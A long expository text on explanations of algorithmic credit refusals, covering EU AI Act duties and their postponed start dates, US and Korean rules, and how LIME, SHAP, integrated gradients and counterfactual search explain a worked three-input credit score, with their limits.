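Article 11 requires the provider to write technical documentation before the system goes on the market and to keep it up to date. Annex IV sets out the contents, which include the general logic of the system and its algorithms, the main design choices and the assumptions behind them, what the system is designed to optimise, the relevance of its parameters, where the training data came from, and test results. The documentation is for authorities and the bodies that assess compliance, so the applicant never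 sees it. In the case of the customer with no credit record, it would show an authority the gap in the training data.

Under Article 13, the system must be transparent enough for the deployer to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately", and it must come with instructions. The instructions must state the system's intended purpose, its level of accuracy, the circumstances that may create risks and, where appropriate, how it performs for particular groups. The provider must also describe any ability the system has to give information that helps explain its output.

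Much of Article 13 resembles self-descriptiveness, although it lets the provider put the information in separate instructions. It also requires those instructions to be "concise, complete, correct and clear", whereas the draft ISO/IEC measure does not require correctness.

It is unclear how much explanation "interpret" requires. A loan officer who sees 0.75 needs to know that it is a probability of default and not, say, a creditworthiness score out of one. Good instructions can explain that for any model. If interpreting the output also means knowing why this applicant received 0.75, the provider may have to build in an explanation tool or choose a simpler model. The requirement to describe such tools applies only "where applicable", which suggests that not every high-risk system needs one. But Article 13 also requires a type and degree of transparency that lets deployers meet their own obligations.

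Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it. Those people must be able to understand its capacities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. The article mentions interpretation tools as one way to help. A separate provision requires deployers to assign oversight to competent people. The bank's loan officer must therefore have enough information to recognise that a prediction for an empty credit file deserves little trust.

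### The right to an explanation in Article 86

Unlike those three articles, *Article 86*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, gives the applicant a right directly. It entitles an affected person to obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the ..." in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except systems used in critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

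Article 86 covers some decisions that the GDPR may miss. Suppose the loan officer carefully considers both the model's prediction and the applicant's file before refusing the loan. The decision may not be "solely" automated, so the applicant may have no right to an explanation under Article 15 of the GDPR. But the officer still relied on the model's output, which could be enough for Article 86.

The applicant would also learn different things. Article 86 covers the deployer's decision and the AI system's part in it. The bank might explain that the model predicted a high risk of default, that the officer gave this prediction the most weight, and that the short credit history was the other main reason. The article does not expressly require the bank to explain how the model reached its prediction, but a court could decide that "clear and meaningful" implies this, particularly when the prediction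 largely determined the outcome.

In *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), BEUC, a federation of European consumer organisations, argues for a generous interpretation of Article 86. It says the reasoning in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* should carry over, because the Court decided what information was meaningful by considering what people needed it for. People who receive an explanation under Article 86 may want to complain to an authority that the deployer or provider has broken the AI Act, so BEUC argues that the explanation should help them recognise a breach, such as biased data or missing human oversight.

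The argument follows the Court's method, but it depends on a broad reading of the words "main elements of the decision". A bank could describe those elements accurately and completely without discussing how the provider validated its model. Authorities can find that information in the technical documentation, and they are better able to judge it than most applicants. BEUC's procedural proposals are easier to accept. It wants deployers to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request. It also wants them to give reasons within a fixed time if they decline to explain, whereas Article 86 sets no deadline.

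The article also applies only "to the extent that" EU law does not already provide the right elsewhere. BEUC notes that if the GDPR's right to an explanation applies, Article 86 does not. An applicant refused by a fully automated decision would normally rely on the GDPR. Cases are more difficult when the GDPR provides only part of the explanation Article 86 requires, such as an account of the model but not of how the loan officer used it. The phrase "to the extent" suggests that Article 86 would then supply the rest.

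### Two readings of the start date

Less than a month before the AI Act's main start date of 2 August 2026, the European Parliament and Council adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postpones Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III. Those sections contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, the requirements in Articles 11, 13 and 14, and the obligations of providers and deployers. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The reasons given in the regulation are that technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the necessary authorities.

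Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which the regulation did not postpone. On one reading, the right has therefore applied since 2 August 2026. The *Article 86* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gave that date before the amendment, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms that the general start date did not change, except for provisions with their own dates. The guide *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) treats August 2026 as the start for whatever the amendment did not postpone. Legislators listed the postponed sections precisely and could have included Article 86. Annex III, which lists the relevant systems, is not in a postponed section either.

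On the other reading, Article 86 covers no systems until December 2027. It applies to a "high-risk AI system", and a system in Annex III is legally high-risk because Article 6 classifies it as such. Nearly all of Article 6 is postponed until that date. AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, gives 2 December 2027 as the date for obligations concerning high-risk systems in Annex III, but doesn't mention Article 86 specifically. This reading also avoids odd results. If the right already applied, banks would have to explain the role of systems whose providers did not yet have to supply instructions, and applicants could ask about systems that the bank did not yet have to tell them it used.

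Article 111 also supports this second reading. As amended in 2026, it applies the AI Act to operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before the postponed date only if the systems' design changes significantly after that date. Deployers count as operators, and any system a bank uses today was on the market before December 2027. Taken literally, Article 111 would therefore excuse the bank from Article 86 for now, even if the right to an explanation had formally taken effect. A supporter of the earlier date could reply that the preamble presents this exemption mainly as relief for providers, who would otherwise have to redesign or recertify their products, and that explaining a decision requires neither.

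The later date seems more likely to apply, but no official guidance settles the question. The Commission's AI Act Service Desk shows the text of Article 86 as of 27 July 2026 without marking any amendment or giving a start date. For now, an applicant would be unwise to rely on Article 86 alone when the GDPR offers a right that certainly applies.

Under Article 111, a credit model that first goes on the market in November 2027 could stay outside Articles 11, 13 and 14 for as long as its design does not change significantly. The preamble to the regulation also allows the provider to keep selling further copies of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030. People may therefore have different rights to an explanation depending on the age of the software that assessed them.

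### Guidelines and standards still in draft

The Commission published the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) in May. A newsletter, EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), reported that the final version was due by the end of the year. The guidelines should help a company decide whether its system is high-risk, and so whether the explanation duties can apply to it. But they are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively (European Commission, 2026). Further guidelines on the obligations of providers and deployers are to follow.

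The amended Act specifically requires guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, which include the duties on documentation, transparency and oversight, and on Articles 25 and 26, but not on Article 86. BEUC had asked for guidelines on Article 86 in January, and the Commission may still write some. Deployers can get some unofficial help from *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a manual on Article 86 that the Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center wrote for the Austrian social affairs ministry. It includes a part on responding to requests, but it predates the postponement.

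Providers are also waiting for harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request and the EU then cites in its Official Journal. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of the Act. These standards matter for Article 13 because "sufficiently transparent" gives an engineer little to test against.

The planned standard on transparency is part of the AI trustworthiness framework, a series whose structure has changed. In ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229:2025* (2025), an earlier listing from Serbia's standards institute, Part 1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight together. In the current listing from iTeh Standards, *AI trustworthiness framework*, Part 1 (prEN 18229-1) covers only logging, the automatic recording of what a system does. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists transparency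 separately as prEN 18229-2. Human oversight is now Part 3, and the German public consultation on it closed on 7 October 2026, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The prefix "prEN" marks a draft, so none of the three yet gives providers a presumption of compliance.

The development of these standards has also drawn criticism. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman called for more openness from the organisations that develop them (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The contents matter to applicants as well as engineers, because a standard based on a narrow reading of Article 13 could leave banks with little information to pass on to them.

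### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American law takes a different approach, which began with rules on credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender that refuses an application to notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving the completed application. The notice must either give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Saying only that the applicant fell short of the required score or the lender's internal standards is not enough.

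The duty applies whether a person, a formula or a neural network made the decision, so an applicant does not have to show that it was "solely" automated. The official commentary on Regulation B requires the lender to give the reasons it actually used, even if their connection with creditworthiness is not obvious. If a scoring system counted the age of an applicant's car against them, the notice must mention the age of the car. The European requirement to explain what the controller "actually applied" is similar but came decades later.

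In other respects the American duty requires less. The commentary suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help, and the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, the lender can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. The sample notice includes "no credit file", which would be enough for the customer whose record was empty.

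Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a company that refuses someone because of a credit score from a consumer reporting agency must also disclose the score it used and the key factors that lowered it. This duty would have helped CK, who received a good score that evidently was not the one behind the refusal. An American company that did the same would have broken a much more specific rule than the one on "meaningful information".

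In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, said that lenders could not use an algorithm if its complexity prevented them from giving specific reasons for their decisions. The agency withdrew dozens of guidance documents in 2025, but the duty to give reasons comes from the statute and the regulation, and neither has an exception for complex models.

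### Technical feasibility in South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It covers AI in general. Its "high-impact" category, much like the EU's high-risk category, includes loan screening and recruitment. Article 34 requires businesses that develop or offer high-impact AI to prepare and carry out a plan for explaining the system's final results, the main criteria behind them and an outline of the data used to train it. American lenders do not have to provide an outline of the training data. The government said it would not impose fines for at least the first year.

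However, the duty applies only as far as explanation is technically feasible. Article 3 of the Act, on general principles, similarly limits what affected people can expect to what is technically and reasonably possible. This is nearly the opposite of paragraph 61 of the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment, under which complexity does not excuse a failure to explain. The Korean limit avoids requiring explanations that nobody knows how to give, but it may also reward companies for choosing models that are harder to explain. A lender that uses a small decision tree can always explain a refusal, so it has to, while a lender that uses a large neural network can argue that less explanation is feasible. In the EU, the second lender would have to find an explanation that is both intelligible and true, or use a model for which it can give one.

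## Feature attributions and counterfactuals as reasons for one decision

A lender that uses a neural network needs a separate method to find the reasons for a refusal, because nobody can read them off the network's weights. Most such methods produce either feature attributions or counterfactual explanations. A feature attribution gives each input a number for its share in an output, while a counterfactual explanation describes changes to the input that would have changed the output. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) reports that American lenders typically score inputs with one of two attribution methods, SHAP or LIME, and list the few highest-scoring inputs in their letter to the applicant.

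### A credit score with three inputs

Suppose a lender calculates

score = 30·I + 10·H + 40·I·N

where I is 1 for an applicant with sufficient income, H is 1 for a long stay at one address, and N is 1 for no missed payments. Each is otherwise 0. Approval needs 60 points. The last term is an interaction: a clean payment record is worth 40 points, but only to someone who also has sufficient income.

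One applicant has lived at the same address for years but has a low income and has missed payments. The lender refuses her with a score of 10. There are only eight possible applicants:

| Income (I) | Address (H) | Payments (N) | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Refused |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Refused |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 | Refused (the applicant) |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 | Refused |
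| 1 | 0 | 0 | 30 | Refused |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 40 | Refused |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 70 | Approved |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 80 | Approved |

Anyone can read this formula without an explanation method, so it is easy to check each method's explanation against it.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which fits a simple model to the original model's behaviour around one input. The program makes many variations of the input, for example by deleting words from a text, and runs the original model on each. It gives more weight to variations that are closer to the input, then fits a simple model, usually a linear one with few terms, to the weighted results. The coefficients are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for

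ξ(x) = the g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where f is the original model, g the simple one, and Ω(g) a penalty for complexity. L is the error of g near the input x, normally the sum of π(z)·(f(z) − g(z))² over all the variations z. The weight π(z) is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from x to z and σ sets how fast the weight falls.

For the credit score, the program can use all eight applicants. Suppose that each changed input cuts the weight to a quarter. The terms 30·I and 10·H are already linear, so only the interaction needs approximating. Applicants with N = 1 carry a fifth of the total weight (¼ out of 1¼), so sufficient income brings an average of 40 × ⅕ = 8 extra points through the interaction. The same reasoning gives N a coefficient of 8, and the result is

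g = −1.6 + 38·I + 10·H + 8·N

If all eight applicants count equally, the fraction rises from a fifth to a half, and the result is g = −10 + 50·I + 10·H + 20·N. Address now matters less than payments, where before it mattered more, although only the width of the neighbourhood has changed.

A LIME explanation uses g to approximate the model near this applicant. The approximation can be quite rough. Here, the two versions give her 8.4 and 0 points, while the real score is 10. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that a model may be too non-linear, even close to the input, for any linear explanation to be faithful, and they suggested telling users how well g fits.

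A rough explanation can still expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. The explanations showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which comes from the message headers. That word appeared in 22% of the training examples, nearly all of them about atheism, so the classifier would probably fail on other texts.

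### Shapley values

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based SHAP on the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a team's winnings among its members. Here the inputs are the team. The calculation starts from a baseline, such as a typical or an ideal applicant, and switches the inputs one by one to the real applicant's values. An input's share is the change in output when its turn comes, averaged over every possible order:

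φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

M is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. v(S) is the output when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the baseline's. The fraction is the proportion of orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i.

Take the baseline (1,1,1), an applicant with everything in their favour, who scores 80. The refused applicant has the same value for address, so address gets 0. That leaves two orders that matter:

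- Income first: the score falls from 80 to 10, a change of −70. Payments then change nothing.
- Payments first: the score falls from 80 to 40, a change of −40. Income then takes it from 40 to 10, a change of −30.

The average is (−70 − 30)/2 = −50 for income and (0 − 40)/2 = −20 for payments. These add up to −70, the full change from 80 to 10.

The applicant differs from the baseline (0,0,0), which scores 0, only in her address, so address gets +10 and the other inputs get 0. Income was the main reason for her score against the first baseline but contributes nothing against this one. Both results are valid because they explain different gaps. The first divides up her shortfall from an ideal applicant, and the second divides up her lead over an applicant whose inputs are all zero.

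SHAP usually averages over many baselines drawn from data. If half of them were (1,1,1) and half (0,0,0), income would get −25, payments −10 and address +5. These add up to −30, the difference between the applicant's score of 10 and the average score of 40. The explanation of her refusal therefore depends on which people the lender compares her with.

Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties: the shares add up to the model's actual output, a missing input gets no share, and an input's share never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes more. The first property is an advantage over LIME, whose explanation did not match the applicant's score. But the proof assumes a definition of a "missing" input, which the choice of baseline sets in the example.

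The decision is harder when inputs are correlated. Lundberg and Lee defined the model's output with an input missing as its average output among people who share the known inputs, but they simplified the calculation by treating the inputs as independent. Software that does this may run the model on combinations of inputs that almost no one has, such as a very low income and a very large mortgage.

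Calculating Shapley values exactly also takes a lot of computation. A credit model with 23 inputs has about 8.4 million subsets of inputs, so programs usually take a sample. One version, Kernel SHAP, is a form of LIME with the weights chosen so that the regression produces Shapley values.

### Integrated gradients

A neural network's gradient, which is how fast the output changes as each input changes slightly, takes little computation. If the inputs of the credit score could vary continuously, the applicant's gradient would be 30 for income, 10 for address and 0 for payments. The zero correctly reflects that a better payment record alone would not help her. But gradients can miss inputs that clearly mattered. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. On the flat part the gradient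 is zero, even though the input raised the output.

Their solution was to add up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

F is the network, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. On the line from the baseline (1,1,1) to the applicant, income and payments both equal 1 − α. The slope for income is 30 + 40(1 − α), which averages 50, and the slope for payments is 40(1 − α), which averages 20. Income and payments each fall by 1, so their attributions are −50 and −20. Address doesn't change, so its attribution is 0. With (0,0,0) as the baseline instead, the attributions are +10 for address and 0 for income and payments.

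These are the Shapley values again, but the two methods agree here only because the interaction is a simple product. They differ in an example that Sundararajan and colleagues discuss, the smaller of two inputs, min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0,0) and an input of (1,3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, whereas the Shapley value splits it equally between x₁ and x₂. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other".

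Integrated gradients also depends on inputs that no applicant can have. Suppose a programmer writes the interaction as 40·I²·N. Since I is always 0 or 1, every possible applicant gets the same score as before, and the Shapley values stay the same. But integrated gradients now attributes about −57 to income and about −13 to payments, because the line passes through fractional values of I, such as 0.5, where the two formulas differ. This matters less for images, where a half-bright pixel is normal.

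### Counterfactual search

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people what would have led to a different decision. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, write the search as

minimise ‖v‖ subject to c(x + v) ≠ c(x)

where c is the decision and v the change to the input. For the refused applicant, the search would begin with single changes. Sufficient income alone gives 40 points, a clean payment record alone leaves her on 10, and losing her long stay at one address takes her to 0. Only one pair of changes works, income and payments together, which gives 80. The explanation would be: "You would have been approved with sufficient income and no missed payments."

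The counterfactual describes the score at only one other point, and it doesn't give each feature's share of the score. But if the search has found the smallest change that would alter the decision, no smaller change would have been enough, which is what the applicant needs to know about changing her income alone.

Search programs for large models are rarely guaranteed to find the smallest change. Günther and colleagues call a counterfactual "strong" if it has this guarantee and "weak" if it only leads to a different decision. A weak counterfactual for the applicant is (1,0,1), which scores 70. She would be told that she needed sufficient income, no missed payments and a shorter stay at her address. The lender would approve that combination, but the shorter stay would lower her score by 10 points. Which change is smallest also depends on how the lender measures distance, including how many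 euros of income it treats as equal to a missed payment.

### Correct answers to different questions

| Account | What it measures | Income | Payments | Address |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Effect of a very small change | 30 | 0 | 10 |
| LIME, narrow | Slope of the best linear fit nearby | 38 | 8 | 10 |
| LIME, equal weights | Slope of the best linear fit overall | 50 | 20 | 10 |
| Shapley, baseline (1,1,1) | Share of the shortfall from 80 | −50 | −20 | 0 |
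| Shapley, baseline (0,0,0) | Share of the lead over 0 | 0 | 0 | +10 |
| Counterfactual | Smallest change that leads to approval | Change | Change | Keep |

All six rows are correct, given what each one measures, but a reader may mistake one measure for another. An applicant who sees "income: −50" could easily think that sufficient income would raise her score from 10 to the 60 she needs, when it would raise it only to 40 and she would be refused again. The −50 is an average of two effects of low income: −70 for someone with a clean payment record and −30 for someone without one, as in her case. Similarly, she could read "payments: −20" to mean that a clean record would gain her 20 points, but on its own it would gain her none.

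A lender that uses attributions should therefore name the baseline and say that the numbers don't predict the effect of changing an input. Approved applicants make a sensible baseline for a refusal, because the applicant presumably wants to know how she differs from them. The baseline (0,0,0) yields only a point in her favour, which is true but doesn't explain the refusal. Because lenders can choose the baseline, they can also manipulate explanations deliberately, as a later section discusses.

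### Disagreement in practice

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. One recalled that a past bankruptcy counted towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

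Krishna and colleagues turned the interviewees' descriptions into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the proportion of the top k inputs that two explanations share. Others also require the same position, the same sign or both. They then compared LIME, Kernel SHAP, integrated gradients and three other gradient methods on four datasets, two about people, one of news texts and one of images. On a small neural network that classified news, most pairs of methods placed fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when the inputs were whole patches, but integrated gradients and another gradient method had almost no correlation when the inputs were single pixels.

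The models are now old and small, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. Disagreement tended to be worse with more inputs and with more complex models, and these patterns may matter more today than the figures.

Krishna and colleagues suggest that complexity makes it harder for methods to find "the true explanation", and so they make different errors. This must sometimes happen, but the credit score shows that methods can disagree without any being wrong. The two Shapley explanations have a feature agreement of zero for k = 1, even though both come from the same method, applied without error to a three-term formula. Nearly all the interviewees knew that the numbers from different methods weren't comparable, yet many still expected the same inputs to rank highest.

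In a follow-up survey on how practitioners resolve these conflicts, 86% of the responses described an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or admitted to not knowing what to do. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the explanation methods agree about them. That would spare users some confusion, but the methods could agree without showing the applicant what would happen if her income rose. It would be better to choose the method based on what she needs to know.

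### Explanations that change

The same method can also give a different explanation of the same decision when it is run again. LIME normally uses a random sample of variations, so a second run may produce different coefficients. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this sampling as one source of uncertainty in LIME's explanations. A larger sample reduces the problem. Random starting points can also affect counterfactual searches. In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) rated ten methods from 1 to 5 on several properties. For stability, LIME and the counterfactual program DiCE both got 1, while SHAP got 4. These scores are expert judgements rather than measurements. ChatGPT drafted them, and Sovrano and colleagues changed every draft after reviewing the literature.

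Some instability in explanations remains however much computing power is used. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, proved that in general no single attribution method can always point towards a change that helps and also give similar people similar explanations. These aims conflict where the best route to approval switches. Of two nearly identical applicants, one may be slightly closer to approval through higher income and the other through lower debt, so good advice for them has to differ sharply. Fokkema and colleagues extend the result to counterfactuals and suggest that a method could avoid the conflict by giving several explanations at once. This seems reasonable, since both applicants would probably like to hear about both routes.

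Retraining the model can also change the explanation. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) surveyed 77 public datasets and found that in 68% of them, rankings of the most important inputs were unstable when they retrained the model with a different random seed. They also gave a computer-checked proof that this instability is unavoidable when inputs are correlated. Suppose that income and the ratio of debt to income carry much the same information. Of two equally accurate models, one may rely mostly on income and the other mostly on the ratio. A ranking that is true of each model must then change from one to the other, unless it leaves the two inputs unranked.

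Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the attributions of at least 25 models and reporting ties. This is good advice for a researcher who wants to know which inputs matter in the data, but it is less suitable for explaining a refusal to an applicant. The theorem is about rankings for a whole model, not for one decision, and the lender used only one of the 25 models to refuse her. If that model relied on income, income is the reason, even if another training run would have made it the debt ratio. An average that includes models the lender never used would describe a procedure that nobody applied to her. She may still complain that the choice of model was arbitrary, but that is a complaint about the decision rather than its explanation.

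### What the impossibility theorems prove

The applicant's misreading of "income: −50" is an instance of a general problem. Compare the lender's formula with a simpler one:

- 30·I + 10·H + 40·I·N
- 50·I + 10·H + 20·N

Both formulas give the applicant 10 points and the ideal applicant 80. With the ideal applicant as the baseline, both give the same Shapley values of −50 for income, −20 for payments and 0 for address. But if only her income changes to match the ideal applicant's, the first formula gives her 40 points and the second gives her 60, so the second lender would approve her. Nobody could tell from the attributions alone which lender she is dealing with.

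Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this can happen with almost any behaviour and any attribution. Their theorem covers methods that are complete, meaning that the shares add up to the difference between the output and the baseline's output, and linear, meaning that if the model simply adds up separate effects, each input's share depends only on its own effect. SHAP and integrated gradients are both. (Caraker and colleagues describe the theorem as showing that the two properties cannot coexist, which is a mistake.)

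Suppose someone looks at an attribution and has to decide whether raising an input would raise or lower the output. Call the probability of a correct answer in the worst case "specificity" if the output would rise and "sensitivity" if it would fall. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

which is no better than tossing a coin. It depends on two assumptions. The input must be able to vary continuously around its present value, with some of the baseline lying outside the range in question. And the set of models that the person can't rule out must be rich enough to combine any behaviour within that range with simple straight-line behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second assumption. The proof then works much like the pair of formulas above: for any behaviour near the applicant and any attribution, some model in the set has both.

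Several things remain possible under the theorem:

- If the model is known to be linear, most attribution methods identify its behaviour correctly.
- For sufficiently small changes, the plain gradient reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to an input.
- A person who knows something else about the model, beyond the attribution, may do better than chance.
- Anyone who can run the model can simply change the input and see what happens.

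The theorem also concerns the worst case, and attribution methods might do better on ordinary models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested them on small neural networks trained on eight standard datasets, including one on credit approval. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not on images. Like the disagreement study, these experiments are from 2022 and used models that are tiny by today's standards, so the proof is now the more important part of the paper.

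It may seem odd that Sovrano and colleagues gave SHAP the top mark for identifying the inputs that influence an output. But exact Shapley values do correctly divide an output among its inputs, and Bilodeau and colleagues show that such a division needn't predict how the model will respond to a change. (Testing whether an explanation is true of a model is the subject of the next section.)

In a November 2026 version of their paper, Günther and colleagues ask what an explanation of one prediction lets someone safely conclude about the model's other predictions. They start with all the models that the recipient considers possible and that make the prediction in question, then remove those that would have received a different explanation. The explanation is "informative" if the remaining models can produce fewer patterns of predictions on other cases than the original set could. By this test,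 gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, and SHAP is uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth, even when the recipient gets any finite number of such explanations. SHAP becomes informative if the recipient knows that the tree has a limited depth.

How informative a counterfactual is depends on its guarantee. Strong counterfactuals are always informative in the classes that Günther and colleagues studied, because they rule out approval for everyone closer to the applicant. Weak ones give the decision at only a single point, and a complex model could give any decision right beside it. Cheon and colleagues found a real case of this in a credit model. An applicant using 99% of her available credit would have been approved at 66% but refused at 55%. If she had been told to aim for 66% and had cut her use to 55%, she would have been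 refused again.

"Uninformative" here means that the recipient can rule out nothing with certainty, which is a strict standard. Günther and colleagues leave open what people can infer with high probability, and they accept that such explanations are useful for finding bugs. In practice, a lender should also state how simple the model is, or over what range it has checked a suggested change. Such checks are feasible, since Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, for a model whose output can't change too steeply, about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of cases in which changing ten inputs by 5% moves the output by more than 1%, without any false alarms.

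### Attribution for large language models

Attribution is harder when the model is a large language model and the inputs are the words of a prompt. A prompt of 1,000 words has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ subsets, so any method can try only a tiny fraction of them. Someone also has to decide what to explain, because the output is a whole text rather than a single score. It is also unclear how to represent a missing word. Deleting it may leave an ungrammatical sentence. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest replacing the word's numerical code with zeros as a neutral baseline for text, but those zeros don't correspond to any word.

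ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, makes the problem smaller by working with whole sentences. It removes random sets of sentences from the documents supplied to a language model, measures how much less likely the model's original answer becomes, and fits a linear model with few terms to the results, much as LIME does. SPEX, which Kang and colleagues presented in 2025, handles around a thousand inputs and looks for interactions as well as separate effects. This is feasible only because the method relies on the assumption that few of the possible interactions matter. For the credit score, a method of this kind could report the 40 points for income and payments together, without having to split them.

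These methods can show a user which passages an answer depended on, which helps in checking whether a chatbot used the document it cites. They don't show how the model got from the passage to the answer. The theorems of Günther and colleagues cover only tabular data, so they aren't evidence for or against attribution for text, although a language model is certainly not the kind of simple function for which explanations were informative in their paper.

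### Reasons that the applicant cannot act on

Cheon and colleagues object to many existing explanations because they give people "reasons without recourse". They propose scoring each input by the chance that changing it would lead to approval:

μⱼ = Pr( f(x + a) = approval | a ∈ Aⱼ )

The set Aⱼ contains the possible changes to input j, along with their knock-on effects, and excludes impossible changes such as becoming younger. Of the people whom a simple statistical model refused on FICO's home equity data, 41% could have gained approval by changing one input, 37% needed to change at least two, and 22% would have been refused whatever they did. Yet 77% of the SHAP explanations and 93% of the LIME explanations listed no input that could have led to approval on its own.

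These figures show a serious failure if an explanation is meant to help people get the next loan. But the applicant with 10 points shows a limit of the proposed score. No single change would get her approved, so all her inputs score zero, and a letter based on the scores would give her no reasons. For such cases, Cheon and colleagues recommend a warning that inputs may have to change together. A counterfactual would serve her better because it names both changes she needs.

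When an applicant can't make any change that would help, Cheon and colleagues suggest that the lender could withhold the explanation and notify its developers or a regulator. This seems wrong. In their own example, the most accurate model refuses everyone aged 60 or over, whatever their savings. A 65-year-old with ample savings could be told, "You would have been approved if you had been under 60." She can't get younger, but her age is the reason for her refusal, and she would need to know that to challenge the decision as discriminatory, so withholding the explanation would protect the lender more than her.

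Wachter and colleagues distinguish three purposes for explanations: to understand a decision, to contest it and to alter future decisions. A counterfactual about something a person can't change still serves the first two purposes, but not the third. The refused applicant's missed payments are a less extreme case. She can't undo them, but if she knows she paid on time, the explanation tells her which record to have corrected. American law similarly requires a lender to give its principal reasons whether or not the applicant can do anything about them.

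Conversely, a change that someone could easily make is not always a good reason for a decision. Cheon and colleagues describe an applicant with a monthly income of 4,100 who would have been approved if his income had been at least 581 lower. He could arrange that, but nobody should advise it, and the lender should treat the explanation as evidence that its model is faulty.

Lenders could help applicants by separating reasons from advice in their letters. The reasons would cover everything that made the difference, such as age and past events. The advice would cover only changes that the applicant can make, with their direction and size, and the lender would state plainly if there are none. Even good advice can go out of date, because it is based on the model that produced the refusal. The lender may replace that model during the two years an applicant spends raising her income and repairing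 her payment record.

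## Faithfulness and how it is tested

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines an explanation's faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process, and warns researchers not to confuse this with plausibility. For example, a rejected loan applicant can judge whether the reasons in the lender's letter sound plausible, but she can't run the model to check whether they are true.

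The applicant from the previous section had a low income, missed payments and a long stay at one address, and she scored 10 of the 60 points she needed. Explanations of her refusal, and of one other model, can illustrate all four combinations:

- Plausible and faithful: "We would have approved you with sufficient income and no missed payments." This sounds sensible, and it is how the lender's formula works.
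- Plausible but unfaithful: "We would have approved you if you had not missed any payments." Most people would believe this, but a clean record alone would have left her on 10 points.
- Faithful but implausible: "This message is about atheism because it contains the word 'Posting'." It sounds like a mistake, but the newsgroup classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues examined did rely on that word.
- Neither: "We refused you because you have lived at your address for too long." Few people would believe this, and her long stay actually earned her points.

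Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who reads an explanation of why a model predicted that a defendant would reoffend and wrongly believes it describes how the model reached that prediction.

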